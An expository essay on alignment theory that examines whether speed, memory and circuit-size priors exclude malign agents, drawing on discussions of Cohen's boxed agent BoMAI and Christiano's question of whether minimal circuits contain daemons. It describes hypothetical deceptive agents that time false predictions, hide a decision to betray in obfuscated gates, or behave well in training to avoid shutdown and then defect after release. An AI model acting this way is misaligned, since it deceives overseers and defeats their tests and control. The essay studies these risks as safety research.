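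### Average and worst cases

So far each program has printed one sequence. A program that answers many questions has a running time for each, and a prior can penalize either the average or the longest.

Suppose a program answers 999 questions in 100 steps each and one hard question in a million. Its worst case is a million steps and its average is about 1,100. If it spent a million steps on every question, its worst case would stay the same but its average would rise about 900-fold. Under a weight of 1/t, where t is the average number of steps, the program's weight would fall by nearly ten bits. Paul Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, prefers to penalize the average because a limit on the worst case leaves a program free to use spare time on easy questions for something else. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) also defines speed by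 the number of steps on an average input. However, the average depends on the distribution of questions, so penalizing it has almost no effect on what a program does with a very rare question.

### Counting gates instead of steps

For circuits, the average and the worst case are the same, because every gate computes its output on every input. Circuits also solve a problem with penalizing only time.

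The weights in a prior have to add up to a finite number, or we can't turn them into probabilities. Consider a program that prints a 0 and stops after three steps. We can put any code after the stop instruction without changing the running time, because the machine will never reach it, so there are infinitely many programs with the same running time. If the weight depends only on time, they all have the same weight, and however small it is, the total is infinite. A penalty on length avoids this, because there are only 2^l programs of l bits.

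Whether weights based on running time have a finite total depends on the machine. Filan and colleagues use a machine that must read a whole program before the program counts as having printed x, so an l-bit program takes at least l steps. Weights of 2^(−t), where t is the running time, have a finite total on that machine, but only because t includes the time needed to read the program. Weights of 1/t would still fall too slowly to offset the exponential growth in the number of programs as length increases.

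Only finitely many circuits have a given number of inputs and gates. We can describe a circuit by listing each gate's type and the sources of its two input wires. In a circuit with 100 inputs and 900 gates, each wire has at most 1,000 possible sources, so specifying its source takes about ten bits. A gate's two wires and type take about 22 bits, so the whole circuit takes roughly 20,000 bits. If we weight circuits based on this length, the weights have a finite sum. Hubinger therefore calls the number of gates a type of description length, with a built-in preference for simplicity.

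Gate count is description length in a language without loops, so every repeated step adds to it. This makes it much more like the linear penalty than like S_Kt. *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (2017) states that, for a string that lists a function's outputs, KT and the size of the smallest circuit for the function are each at most a polynomial in the other, apart from logarithmic factors. No such relation holds for a penalty that uses only the logarithm of time. A commenter on Hubinger's essay complained that people working on these ideas often treat priors on circuits and priors on programs as equivalent. The complaint is fair, since 10^120 steps can add only 400 bits under a prior on programs but something like 10^120 gates under a prior on circuits.

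Christiano's *Open question* moves from the fastest way to solve a problem to the smallest circuit, but the two can be very different. Suppose a table holds a yes or no for each of the roughly one billion possible 30-bit questions. On a machine that can jump to any place in its memory, a program can look up an answer in a few dozen steps. A circuit that holds the same table in the obvious way needs around a billion gates. If some formula gives the same answers with 10,000 gates, the smallest circuit will use that formula or something smaller, while the fastest program may still use the table.

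A small circuit always yields a fairly short and fast program, because a program can evaluate the circuit one gate at a time. But a fast program yields a small circuit only if the program is also short.

Depth is closer to the everyday meaning of speed. The table of a billion answers needs a depth of only a few dozen, because the circuit can halve the remaining candidates at each stage. Penalizing depth alone therefore does little to discourage an enormous circuit.

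Hubinger sees an advantage in gate count because it doesn't require anyone to choose an exchange rate between program length and running time. Priors on programs do, and the choice can decide, for instance, whether the time a deceptive program spends on planning outweighs the bits it saves. But the balance built into gate count could be wrong, and Hubinger knows of no strong reason to think that it is right for safety or that it isn't.

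### What a strong time penalty selects

If programs are judged only by running time, the best one is usually a lookup table, which stores the answers from training and computes nothing. It can't answer questions that aren't in the table. Hubinger and Colognese both describe this as a drawback of selecting too strongly for speed, although a table stops being practical when the program has to learn from many different tasks.

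Suppose the answers take up a billion bits, and a 1,000-bit program can compute them all in 10^120 steps. S_Kt gives the program a penalty of about 1,400 bits and the table one of more than a billion, so it strongly favours the program. In general, a logarithmic penalty favours the table only if computing the answers takes exponentially more steps than there are bits to store. A linear penalty favours the table once the computation takes more than about a billion steps. Gate count is close to the linear case, because the table needs gates too, and the smallest circuit will compute the answers if that takes fewer gates than storing them.

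Selecting for speed alone doesn't always favor a lookup table. A commenter on Hubinger's essay points out that a circuit can report the last bit of a number at constant depth, while the depth of a table grows with the logarithm of its size. The commenter suggests measuring speed in a model where gates and wires take up space and signals take time to travel. Looking up an entry then takes at least as long as a signal takes to cross the table, and for a three-dimensional table that time grows with the cube root of the number of entries. A lookup among a billion entries would take about 1,000 units of time, compared with about 30 when speed is measured by depth.

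A strong penalty also favours unrolled loops. Suppose the task is to add up a list of numbers, and every list in training has at most ten. A loop has to check after each number whether it has reached the end. A program with ten additions written out in a row, which treats missing numbers as zero, can run faster. It is correct for every list in training but ignores any number after the tenth. Every Boolean circuit also has a fixed limit on the size of its input.

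Hubinger's main example is a model of perfect spheres that bounce around inside a cube. In training, most spheres hit only their close neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair for a collision, because restricting the check to neighbours would take extra code. A faster program checks only the neighbours. It does well in training but fails once the spheres mix, because it misses collisions between spheres that started far apart.

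Some invented numbers show which penalties would select the faster program. A thousand spheres form 499,500 pairs. If each sphere has six neighbours, only 3,000 pairs need checking, about 167 times fewer. At a weight of 1/t, that saves about 7.4 bits. Code to specify which spheres are neighbours would almost certainly take more than that, so S_Kt favours the general program, and Schmidhuber's prior favours it even more strongly. But a circuit needs separate gates for every pair it checks. If one check takes 1,000 gates, the general circuit needs about 500 million gates and the local one three million, so the smallest circuit that fits the training data is the local one, which fails.

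Hubinger argues in partial defence that a small circuit should still handle collisions at new positions between spheres that are near each other, so it generalizes to some extent. Hubinger adds that if the training data include enough mixing, the local version will make mistakes during training, and selection will rule it out.

Physics may be a harder case for a prior that penalizes time heavily. The equations of the standard model of particle physics fit on a single page, but they take enormous computation to simulate, and Hubinger sees no sign that physics uses any of the known shortcuts. Such a prior would have led us away from the right theory, even though Schmidhuber proposed one as a guide to physics. Hubinger thinks it might do better with things like animals and brains, because evolution selects for low energy use and fast computations tend to use less energy.

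## Whether malign agents survive a time penalty

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor describes a simple prediction task. A person sits in a sealed room, thinks for a year and then types an answer. Other people want the answer today, so they give a predictor the sensor data they have and ask it to predict the rest. A good forecast needs a model of the person and the room, but it shouldn't need a model of a distant civilization with an interest in the answer.

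A time penalty seems to favour the local model over rivals such as Taylor's "zoo", in which aliens set aside real planets that resemble Earth and use nanobots to change what the person in the room types. A program that models a zoo has to model the aliens and their surroundings as well as the room, and the extra computation does not improve its predictions.

Suppose that a model of the room takes 10^25 steps and a model of a whole universe takes 10^120. A weight of 1/t penalises the first by about 83 bits and the second by about 399, which shifts the comparison by 316 bits in favour of the room model. That easily reverses a small advantage, such as the ten bits in the earlier invented example. It wouldn't reverse the advantage in Christiano's illustration, where a rule that reads the highest-energy events in a universe is 400 bits shorter than one that reads a particular camera. A universe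 model with that advantage would still be 84 bits ahead. A weight of 1/t² would double the penalty and favour the room model.

### The penalty on exact physics

These figures assume that the intended hypothesis starts with the room. As in Xu's example of the typist, a program that simulates the universe from the beginning may be shorter than one that starts with the room. If the intended hypothesis is this slower program, the time penalty reduces its weight about as much as that of the aliens' universe, so the ratio between the two weights hardly changes.

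Simulating even the room atom by atom takes a lot of computation. In the 2025 discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one commenter warned that a limit on running time will usually exclude our own universe, which is "insanely compute inefficient". So under a serious time penalty, the intended hypothesis has to be an approximation that predicts what people do without tracking the particles they are made of.

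The other commenter saw no harm in this, because most of science outside particle physics is a search for better approximations. The first commenter replied that when we compare theories, such as evolution and its alternatives, we count the complexity of the theory itself and ignore the approximations we use to work out its consequences.

The difference affects safety because a good approximation may be much longer than the theory behind it. The laws of physics fit on a page, but a fast and accurate model of one person's behaviour probably doesn't. A short program that derives the approximation, such as one that simulates a universe with scientists in it, may therefore have more weight than a program that already contains the approximation.

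### Reasoning about aliens without simulating them

Taylor doesn't expect a speed prior to get rid of the zoo. She argues that a program can reason abstractly about how likely it is that Earth is in a zoo, without explicitly representing the aliens' universe, and that this reasoning can be both short and fast. Her example is a program that takes some laws of physics and applies an algorithm similar to a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved. Kosoy makes essentially the same objection to speed priors.

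A commenter under Taylor's post didn't see how this avoids the time penalty, since the program still has to print particular bits and seems to need a simulation of the aliens to find out which bits they would send. The commenter also couldn't see why an Earth where aliens control the data would get more weight than an Earth that nobody controls, unless the weights of a great many alien hypotheses added up.

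The reply is strongest against a precise attack. If the aliens want the person in the room to type a long message that manipulates its readers, a program that composes the message has to do much of the aliens' thinking. But some conclusions take less computation to reach. A program might infer that most civilizations with an interest in the answer would want the readers to build a certain machine, and raise the probability of that advice. This could distort the forecast even if the program's reasoning about the aliens were wrong.

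A thousand alien programs, each with a hundredth of the intended hypothesis's weight, would have ten times its weight in total. But they would control the forecast only if most of them printed the same output.

Taylor also reports Christiano's example of a time penalty that might be severe enough to exclude malign agents. In a neural network whose steps share no parameters, each extra step of computation needs its own parameters set correctly, much as each extra step in a circuit needs its own gates. Christiano thought such networks were probably benign.

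### A sealed room and a loophole

Christiano and Michael Cohen tested these ideas at length in a 2019 online discussion of Cohen's design for a safe agent. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and types in rewards. BoMAI tries to maximize reward only within the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so power over the outside world would come too late to increase its reward.

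BoMAI still has to learn how its actions lead to rewards. It considers a huge class of programs as possible models of the world, updates their weights based on what it observes, and plans with the single most probable one. If that program contained aliens who chose its outputs, the sealed room would not protect against them, because they could use BoMAI's messages to influence the operator.

The first version of the design used a kind of speed prior, which multiplied a model's weight by a constant β, smaller than 1, for every step of computation the model could use per episode. Christiano supposed that β is 0.999 and that an honest simulation of the room takes at least 10^15 steps. The simulation's weight then falls by a factor of about e^(10^12), a penalty of about 1.4 trillion bits.

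Christiano then pointed out a way around the penalty. The prior measured the length of the shortest program that writes out a model, but it didn't penalize that program's running time. A short program could therefore simulate physics in advance, work out the right response to every possible sequence of actions for the first N episodes, and write out a model that consists of a gigantic lookup table. The model itself would run very fast. The program would need extra bits only to describe N, and an enormous N can have a short description. By his estimate, the honest simulation would catch up only after more episodes than any program of about a trillion bits could count to before stopping.

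Until then the speed penalty would have almost no effect, and Christiano thought that malign consequentialists would probably take over. Cohen replied that he couldn't rule it out. He put the chance at perhaps one in five, which he called very high for practical purposes, and conceded the point. His estimate was for this version of the prior, not speed priors in general.

He proposed to penalize the advance computation as well, with a linear penalty of one bit for about every 130 steps.

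Cohen also thought it mattered that BoMAI plans with one model instead of averaging over all of them. In a mixture, he said, consequentialists with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total weight might be able to take over together. They can't pool their weight if the agent uses only the most probable model. Christiano didn't see how this helped, because he expected the simplest model to contain a consequentialist for most possible laws of physics.

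### Aliens who do science

The rest of the exchange concerned whether aliens would predict us better than our own speed prior does, a question that remains even if nobody can avoid the time penalty.

Wei Dai suggested that if simulating physics exactly is too slow, the best available model of the operator may be an alien intelligence that runs efficiently on an ordinary computer and invents its own shortcuts for predicting people. Cohen answered that any such shortcut is an algorithm, and that the prior already includes a program that runs it directly. A program that simulates aliens who decide to run the algorithm, and who later betray us, has to do more work for the same predictions, so the time penalty gives it less weight.

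Dai agreed that the malign program would be slower but not that it would be longer. A fast algorithm for predicting a human directly could take far more bits to specify than an intelligence with a reason to invent one. He compared this to programming a robot that is stranded on a planet without technology and has to reach another star. Writing down every solution it will need would take far more code than writing a general intelligence that wants to get there.

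Christiano put the argument in terms of bits. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to specify and a good fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger. A speed prior that works as intended has to use all N bits to specify the approximation, whereas aliens use n bits to specify the physics and then deduce the approximation.

If the approximation takes 50,000 bits and physics plus a method for doing science takes 2,000 (both numbers are invented), the program that does science is 48,000 bits shorter. Under a weight of 1/t, even 10^120 steps of research would reduce that advantage by only about 400 bits, so the program would still be strongly favored. Under Cohen's revised penalty, it would have to finish the research in about six million steps, which an ordinary processor runs in milliseconds. With a penalty of one bit per step, it would have only 48,000 steps.

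Cohen first objected that Christiano was comparing a prior with a posterior. He said that reasoning about the world means updating on evidence, which a speed prior does too. Christiano replied that the scientists have another advantage, because once they know the laws of physics, they can judge an approximation by working out how closely it follows them, without waiting to see how well it predicts.

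Christiano granted that a speed prior can find the same shortcut, because it includes a program that just does science to make good predictions. He thought this "do science" program would come to dominate, which brings back the original danger if the program has goals. Cohen argued instead that, for any "do science" program, a version that also eventually turns against us must be longer, so the honest version should dominate.

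Cohen's argument works if someone can start from the honest program and add the betrayal as extra code. It's less convincing if the shortest program that does science is an agent that does it for its own reasons. Christiano asked for a concrete search procedure that is neither slower nor longer than every consequentialist, and he counted as a consequentialist even "a petri dish" in which one eventually gains influence. Cohen had no specific algorithm ready. He expected one to exist because the most powerful algorithms that people have found tend to have short descriptions. (Christiano later added that he had misunderstood a detail of Cohen's prior during this part of the discussion. Cohen didn't think the detail changed anything.)

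Whether malign agents survive a time penalty seems to be the central question, and nobody in the discussion settled it. A penalty on running time narrows the range of possible agents. Christiano agreed that it probably rules out whole alien civilizations, but he didn't think it rules out simpler scientists. Dai likewise expected a moderately strong penalty to replace evolved life with an intelligence that somebody could program directly.

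### Whether an agent has to be slower

Cohen also argued that a general intelligence that decides to use some prediction method has to run that method inside itself, which takes many more steps than running it on a machine built for nothing else. Christiano replied that the aliens might avoid this overhead if the simulated physics contained the kind of bug that lets hackers run their own code. They could then escape from the simulation and run their predictor directly on the underlying machine. Dai noted that this isn't possible on every machine, since some languages have no way to treat data as a new program and run it at full speed. Christiano agreed and said it would be fine to choose a machine with that limitation for safety.

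That still leaves an intermediate option, in which a program contains fast versions of the few loops that take up most of a predictor's time and lets the agent handle the rest. Christiano thought that a fast version of the innermost part of a single loop would give almost all the savings. Cohen saw a sliding scale on which a program runs faster but has longer code the more of the predictor it contains ready-made. At the far end, the program is the honest predictor with a betrayal added. He didn't think any point along the scale favoured the agent, but he had arguments only for the two ends.

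Agents might even save time in some settings. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher in the discussion, imagined a world-model containing an agent with its own goals. The agent predicts honestly for every action a human might take. For other actions, it computes the true reward only if the action suits its goals, and otherwise reports zero without computing anything. BoMAI would never try the actions reported as zero, so it would never discover that those predictions were false. Cohen answered that a model that selects actions for their effects outside the room has to compute those effects, while the honest model can skip them. His safety argument assumed that this extra work always makes the malign model slower.

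Dai also worried about the choice of β. If β is very small, the penalty is so heavy that the best model prints random bits. If it's close to 1, the penalty is light enough for slow models with aliens in them to compete. Cohen proposed starting with β too small for the agent to be useful and increasing it gradually. Dai didn't know whether the agent would become useful before it became dangerous, or how anyone could tell in time.

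More data doesn't remove the problem. The penalty applies to the steps per episode, so it stays fixed while evidence accumulates, but an exact model that gained one bit per episode over the best approximation would still need 1.4 trillion episodes to make up the 1.4 trillion bits in Christiano's example. Until then, BoMAI would plan with a series of faster, less accurate models, any of which might contain an agent.

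### What the published paper proves

Cohen and his co-authors then replaced the prior, and their published design penalizes memory instead of time. A model's weight falls by a factor of β for each memory cell it can use during an episode. Between episodes, the model has unlimited memory but can't print anything.

The purpose is to favour models that treat the outside world as frozen while the door is closed. A model that keeps track of events outside the room during an episode needs extra memory for them, while one that updates the outside world afterwards does not. The paper calls a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. The proof has three steps:

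1. If β is small enough, then with probability close to 1 the most probable model eventually uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate one.
2. The most probable model also becomes almost perfectly accurate about what happens under the agent's own policy.
3. By assumption, any model that is this accurate but not benign uses more memory than the perfectly accurate one. So the agent eventually plans only with benign models.

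The argument depends mostly on the assumption in the third step. To support it, the paper compares programs that scored above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, where those that dealt with larger environments used more memory. This makes it plausible that modelling a larger system takes more memory, but the comparison doesn't test models that contain agents.

The change of prior sidesteps the dispute about speed. The penalty doesn't apply to anything a model does between episodes, so a program could simulate an entire civilization then and be penalized only for its own length. If the civilization's plans made the predicted rewards depend on effects outside the room, the assumption would eventually exclude the program, but the theorem doesn't limit how long that could take.

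Christiano had made the same point about the first version. A theorem about the limit allows aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times, as long as they lose some weight each time, and one success might be enough for them. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later treatment of BoMAI, keeps the memory penalty and still makes only informal claims about the period before the guarantee applies. One is that an agent wouldn't become safe in the long run by accident, so the forces that make it safe are probably at work throughout its life. Dai had objected in 2019 that this reassurance would be misleading if aliens could control the agent in the meantime. Cohen agreed, but didn't think they would.

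### Induction with a time limit

A prior with a hard limit on running time is simpler than one with a time penalty. It gives every program of some fixed length the same weight and stops any program that runs too long. With a limit of 10^15 steps, hardly any program could simulate a universe for long enough to produce a civilization.

Giving all strings of a fixed length equal weight still favours simple programs. If the length is 1,000 bits and a program only needs the first 100, the other 900 can be anything. A fraction 2^(−100) of the strings then run that program, which is the weight it would have under the universal prior. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves that the usual error bound still holds for any program within the limits. If the true process is too slow for the time limit, the mixture still does nearly as well as the best fast approximation to it.

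The bound is only useful if a good, fast approximation exists. Bushnaq notes that some problems probably don't have one, and that he can't explain why one so often exists in practice. Changing the programming language adds only the length of a translator to the bound, provided the new machine has somewhat more time and memory.

The 2025 dispute under Wyeth's essay was about whether this bound makes the predictor safe. The commenter who favoured time limits said that the method works and that finite, computable things are easier to reason about. The critic answered that once a time limit excludes real physics, the method succeeds only because it searches a huge number of programs until one fits. The critic added that this program might well be another general predictor with a better prior, and asked how anyone would know that it had no goals of its own.

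The defender didn't think an inner predictor would win, because if it ends up running some program P to make its forecasts, P on its own is almost certainly shorter than P inside a general predictor. The critic disagreed, because an inner predictor can learn P from the data and doesn't have to contain it from the start.

Suppose P is 10,000 bits long, while the inner predictor is 500 bits long and loses 3,000 bits while it learns to predict as well as P does. Its length and loss total 3,500 bits, so once it has caught up it has far more weight than P. The defender's argument holds only if the inner predictor loses at least as many bits while learning as the mixture around it does. A time limit makes this condition more likely to hold, because the inner predictor has to do all its learning within the allowed steps, but doesn't guarantee it.

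### One false prediction

The defender also relied on the error bound. The critic's reply, mentioned earlier, was that an agent can choose when to err.

In a simple example, a mixture contains two programs that print the same bits until step n. One is the intended hypothesis, with 1/5 of the weight, and the other contains a malign agent and has 4/5. At step n, the intended hypothesis correctly prints 0 and the malign program prints 1. The mixture gave 0 a probability of 1/5, so it loses log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The false prediction eliminates the malign program, and the mixture never errs again.

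If the intended hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, this loss is well within the bound. At one prediction per second, step n might come after ten years, or about 315 million correct predictions. Averaged over all of them, the loss is less than a hundred-millionth of a bit per prediction. But this average doesn't reflect the harm done if step n was the prediction that persuaded someone to hand over control of a power grid.

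The defender was right that the damage is limited. When the intended hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty, the total future loss is at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's current share. With a share of 1/5, the limit is 2.3 bits, and the single false prediction causes a loss of that full amount. But nobody can calculate this limit, because nobody knows which program is the intended one.

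The bound also allows more than one betrayal. Rivals with 4, 20 and 100 times the weight of the intended hypothesis could make their false predictions in turn, starting with the heaviest. Each time, the truth would get a probability of 1/5 and the mixture would lose another 2.3 bits. A total loss of 1,000 bits would allow 430 such errors. The critic pointed out that an agent could also make its false predictions about actions that nobody is likely to take. Nobody would ever learn the true outcome, so the agent would lose no weight and could repeat the error. The critic offered to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of how error bounds rule out such agents.

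A time penalty changes this example only if it changes the starting shares. If each program is weighted by 1/t, where t is its running time, the malign program loses its fourfold advantage if it runs four times as long as the intended hypothesis. If both have to model a human brain and the agent's planning adds 1% to the running time, the penalty is about 0.014 bits and the shares hardly change. With a penalty of one bit per step, an extra 1% on a trillion steps would add ten billion bits and eliminate the malign program. A hard time limit doesn't change the shares if both programs finish within it.

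The defender also conceded that the bound assumes programs can only print predictions, whereas a program on a real computer might find a way to interfere with the hardware.

Waiting longer before trusting the predictor doesn't help much either. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* notes that attackers would presumably make their hypothesis diverge only at a late date, so even a long period of passive observation couldn't expose it. The commenter suggests giving little weight to times when the surviving hypotheses disagree and planning around times when they agree.

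Cohen later worked on a related defence for systems that learn to imitate a person. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* proposes that the system ask the person for help whenever plausible models disagree about the probabilities. In the example with two programs, the disagreement at step n would trigger a request, and the person's answer would eliminate the malign program before anyone acted on its prediction. This works only if the intended hypothesis has enough weight to count as plausible, which it probably would with a share of 1/5. If the malign program were 40 bits ahead, the intended hypothesis would have a share of about one in a trillion, and a system that ignored such unlikely models would detect no disagreement.

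## Can the smallest circuit for a task contain a hostile agent?

Nobody can calculate how much of a speed prior's weight belongs to malign agents. In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon, an agent that may stop performing well when that suits it. His example was the smallest circuit that predicts his behaviour to some level of accuracy.

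When a commenter asked what counts as solving a problem, Christiano offered this definition:

- D is a probability distribution over inputs, each a string of n bits.
- R is a function that takes an input and an m-bit output and returns a reward between −1 and 1.
- A circuit C solves the problem if the expected value of R(x, C(x)) is at least 0 when x comes from D.

In a simple case the commenter proposed, D picks a whole number at random, up to some enormous limit, and R gives 1 for the smallest prime above it and −1 for any other answer. A circuit that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so it solves the problem if it is right at least half the time. It's hard to see what an agent would do in such a circuit. Predicting a person is different, because the circuit has to model something that makes plans.

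Only the inputs that D can produce affect the score, so the circuit can do anything on the others. R might also reward outputs that harm us, so even a circuit with no agent in it could be dangerous. Christiano agreed that the claim needs an assumption about R and D to exclude this, and he thought the assumption would be very hard to state.

A favourable answer wouldn't give us a safe predictor, because nobody knows an efficient way to find minimal circuits for large problems, and realistic training doesn't select for size alone. Christiano still cared about the question, partly because he wanted a strong argument that alignment is solved, not just a method that seems to work. He thought proving that minimal circuits can be daemons would be even more interesting than proving that they can't. He would also have accepted a weaker result that identified exactly what makes daemons a concern in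 general and showed that this cause is absent from minimal circuits, without proving that the circuits are safe.

### Skipping to the answer

Christiano argues against daemons in minimal circuits on the grounds that an agent needs gates to reason about whether to cooperate. As an invented example, suppose that a circuit of a million gates contains an agent. Of these, 900,000 gates compute the prediction, and the other 100,000 compute whether a good prediction serves the agent's goals. Those 100,000 gates output "yes" on every input that D can produce.

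We can replace those 100,000 gates with a permanent "yes". The new circuit has the same expected reward and is smaller, so the original wasn't minimal. The new circuit also can't decide to stop predicting well, because we removed the gates that made that decision.

One part of this argument is easy to prove. If a gate has the same value on every input that D can produce, we can replace it with a constant and simplify the gates it feeds into, which gives a smaller circuit with the same score. A minimal circuit therefore can't contain a gate that stays at 0 throughout training and later changes to 1 to trigger a betrayal. An agent would have to spread the decision to betray us over many gates that also vary during training.

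The argument also applies to agents that aren't hostile. Another commenter applied it to a process that honestly tries to predict well using little computation. It seems we could get a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions by removing the parts that do the trying.

*Exorcizing the Speed Prior* makes a similar case for S_Kt. Under this prior, a brute-force search through 2^n candidates adds n bits to a program's penalty, the same as storing the n-bit answer, so searching gives no advantage.

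### Getting the work without the worker

Christiano gave a second version of the intuition. A daemon that solves our problem has to think about it somewhere in the circuit. If the part that does this useful work is smaller than the whole circuit, we should be able to keep it and discard the rest.

He linked this idea to Jessica Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, which gives the example of an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The agent can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. The aliens may supply a design for a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots programmed to serve the aliens.

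In Taylor's toy model, a rocket design is a string of bits, and it works if its hash begins with 100 zeros. A hash function scrambles its input, so the only practical way to find a working design is trial and error. The first bit determines whether the design is treacherous. The aliens know one honest and one treacherous design that work, and they send the treacherous one. The agent can check that the design works, but finding another would take around 2^100 attempts. It would rather have a treacherous rocket than none, so it accepts.

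The aliens have power over the agent only because they know something it doesn't. If the agent could see both designs, it would ignore the aliens and choose the honest one. Taylor found the agent's ignorance odd, since the agent is running the simulation and everything the aliens know is somewhere in its own computation.

Christiano called the circuit question an easy version of this problem. Whoever runs the simulation may be unable to extract what the aliens know, but the smallest circuit is the smallest of all possible circuits, including those nobody could find. In Taylor's example, a circuit can have the honest design wired into it, which takes at most a few hundred gates and requires no aliens or hashing.

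Taylor later came to doubt that the useful work can always be separated from the agent. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, she pictures an agent as a tree. The agent at the top gives subgoals to subagents, which give subgoals to their own subagents, and the goals can become corrupted at every level. She compares this with cancer in whales. A cancer can take over one whale, but any animal that lives as whales do must use resources to suppress cancer. She argues that maximally efficient agents will likewise contain daemons and use resources to defend against them.

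Defences can require a lot of resources. If each of ten levels uses 10% more resources for security and the increases multiply, the total rises by a factor of about 2.6. A circuit that did the same work without subagents would need none of these defences, so Taylor's picture applies to minimal circuits only if some tasks have no such solution. A commenter doubted that well-built minds have this problem, noting that the human visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

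### Wanting food, or wanting to survive

Christiano had blamed daemons in Solomonoff induction on "too much compute". Wei Dai replied that human evolution went wrong because of too little compute. Evolution selected people for how many copies of their genes they passed on. A mind that directly pursued passing on its genes would have to work out how each action affects its descendants, which takes more computation than a brain can manage. Humans instead want things like tasty food and friends, which tended to lead to descendants in our ancestors' environment.

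Dai expected a minimal circuit for the same task to take the same shortcut. It would pursue food and friends directly, even where they no longer lead to descendants.

The removal argument seems to support Dai. Suppose an agent asks before each meal whether eating will help it leave descendants, and for sweet food the answer in training is always yes. Replacing this reasoning with a built-in desire for sweet food makes the circuit smaller and leaves the score unchanged, but gives the agent the wrong goal.

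Christiano thought the point was important and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon wants something that leads to good performance in training, as wanting food led animals to leave descendants during evolution. A downstream daemon wants something that good performance leads to, such as its own survival, and performs well to get it. He conceded that his argument plausibly applies only to downstream daemons. An upstream daemon does not reason about whether to perform well, so the circuit has no such reasoning to delete.

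Another commenter wasn't sure that a human is any smaller than a mind that is built from the same neural machinery but directly pursues its genetic fitness, since goals seem to account for almost none of a brain's size. That may be true of the goals themselves, but in Dai's argument the mind is smaller because it does less of the reasoning that connects a distant goal to the next action, and this reasoning could be most of what a mind does.

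Christiano had always considered upstream daemons more likely but much easier to deal with. If an agent's goal leads it to empower people in training but disempower them in slightly different situations, developers can look for those situations and test them. A downstream daemon is an adversary that waits for the first chance to defect unnoticed, so testing is much less likely to expose it. Dai was less optimistic about upstream daemons because developers might find the problem in testing without learning how to fix it, and less careful projects could take the lead in the meantime.

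An upstream daemon can also become a downstream one. Christiano thought that people who worry about daemons usually imagine this happening as the daemon becomes more capable. A commenter described how it might happen. Training favours an agent because what it wants happens to produce good results. The agent notices what its developers are selecting for and infers that they will shut it down if they discover its real goal. Without changing that goal, it then produces good results on purpose, passes every test and defects after its release.

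This development is harder for a minimal circuit. A circuit has no memory of earlier inputs, so the agent would have to work out its plan again on every input, using gates that add nothing to the score. If we delete them, the upstream daemon remains. The deletion fails if the agent can plan its deception with gates that the task needs anyway. A circuit must have enough gates for its hardest input, and many of them do nothing useful on easier inputs.

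A later review of *Open question* called the distinction necessary for understanding when and how daemons arise. Under this distinction, a minimal circuit can pursue the wrong goal without scheming.

### Why nobody has a proof

Christiano thought the most serious difficulty was the lack of clear concepts. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and some natural definitions give strange results. In the discussion, the researcher Sam Eisenstat considered calling a circuit daemonic if it does more optimizing than its task requires. He then described a task whose minimal circuit meets this definition even though nothing has gone wrong.

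Let f be a function that gives a powerful agent's actions, such as a strong chess player's moves. Let g be the same function with noise, so that 5% of the moves are random. The task is to predict g's moves with a probability of at least 90%. Reproducing the noise would take many gates, so the smallest circuit leaves it out and predicts f's moves, which match g's about 95% of the time. This circuit plays better than the player it is meant to predict, so it pursues that player's goals more effectively than the task requires.

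Eisenstat wanted a definition based only on a circuit's inputs and outputs, because it seemed easier to make precise. Christiano expected better concepts to emerge from work on the problem. He didn't expect to start from a clean definition of "contains daemons" and then prove that some circuit has none, and he recommended choosing definitions that make the theorem provable.

A second difficulty is that a circuit can mix its computations together in extremely complicated ways. In the worst case, someone could have used cryptography to obfuscate the agent, rewriting the circuit so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can work out what its parts do.

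Suppose that a wire d carries the decision to betray us, and d is 0 on every input that D can produce. A simple way to disguise d is to store, instead of d, a bit r that varies with the input and a second bit that equals r when d is 0 and the opposite of r when d is 1. Neither bit is constant in training, so the simple proof about constant gates doesn't apply. But the two bits always agree in training, so we can still shrink the circuit by replacing both with one wire. Cryptographic obfuscation leaves no pattern this easy to find.

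The natural way to prove Christiano's claim is to find a procedure that turns any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller one that solves the same problem. No efficient procedure can do this if the daemon is obfuscated, so Christiano concluded that most of the obvious proof strategies fail.

A commenter answered that the procedure doesn't have to be efficient, since the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists. That is correct, and one inefficient procedure is to list every smaller circuit and test them all. For the 900-gate circuits described earlier, which take about 20,000 bits each, there could be up to 2^20,000 candidates. The search would find a smaller circuit if one existed, but it wouldn't show why one should always exist, which a proof has to do.

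Another commenter asked whether every obfuscated circuit has a plain counterpart that is at least as small. If so, a proof for plain circuits would be a solid argument for all circuits. Christiano said this was why he believed the claim, since obfuscating a circuit makes it larger and so an obfuscated circuit isn't minimal. But he didn't think a proof could set obfuscation aside as a special case, because no clear line separates obfuscated circuits from the rest, and the example only shows how complicated a circuit can be.

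### A circuit that runs anything

The simplest counterexample in the discussion is the smallest circuit that simulates Turing machines, which are idealized computers with unlimited tapes. It takes a 10^100-bit description of a Turing machine and outputs the machine's first 10^100 configurations in order. If that machine simulates a person, the circuit does too, so a minimal circuit can contain a consequentialist.

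The commenter who proposed this example meant to show that the claim is trivially false unless we exclude tasks that have consequentialists embedded in them. Christiano had just said that he expected to need such an assumption. The person in the example comes from the input, and the circuit would run a sorting program just as readily, so the example doesn't show that selecting for small size creates agents. The circuit also gives the correct output every time. A person inside it could do harm only if somebody read the output and acted on it.

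### An opponent that sets a trap

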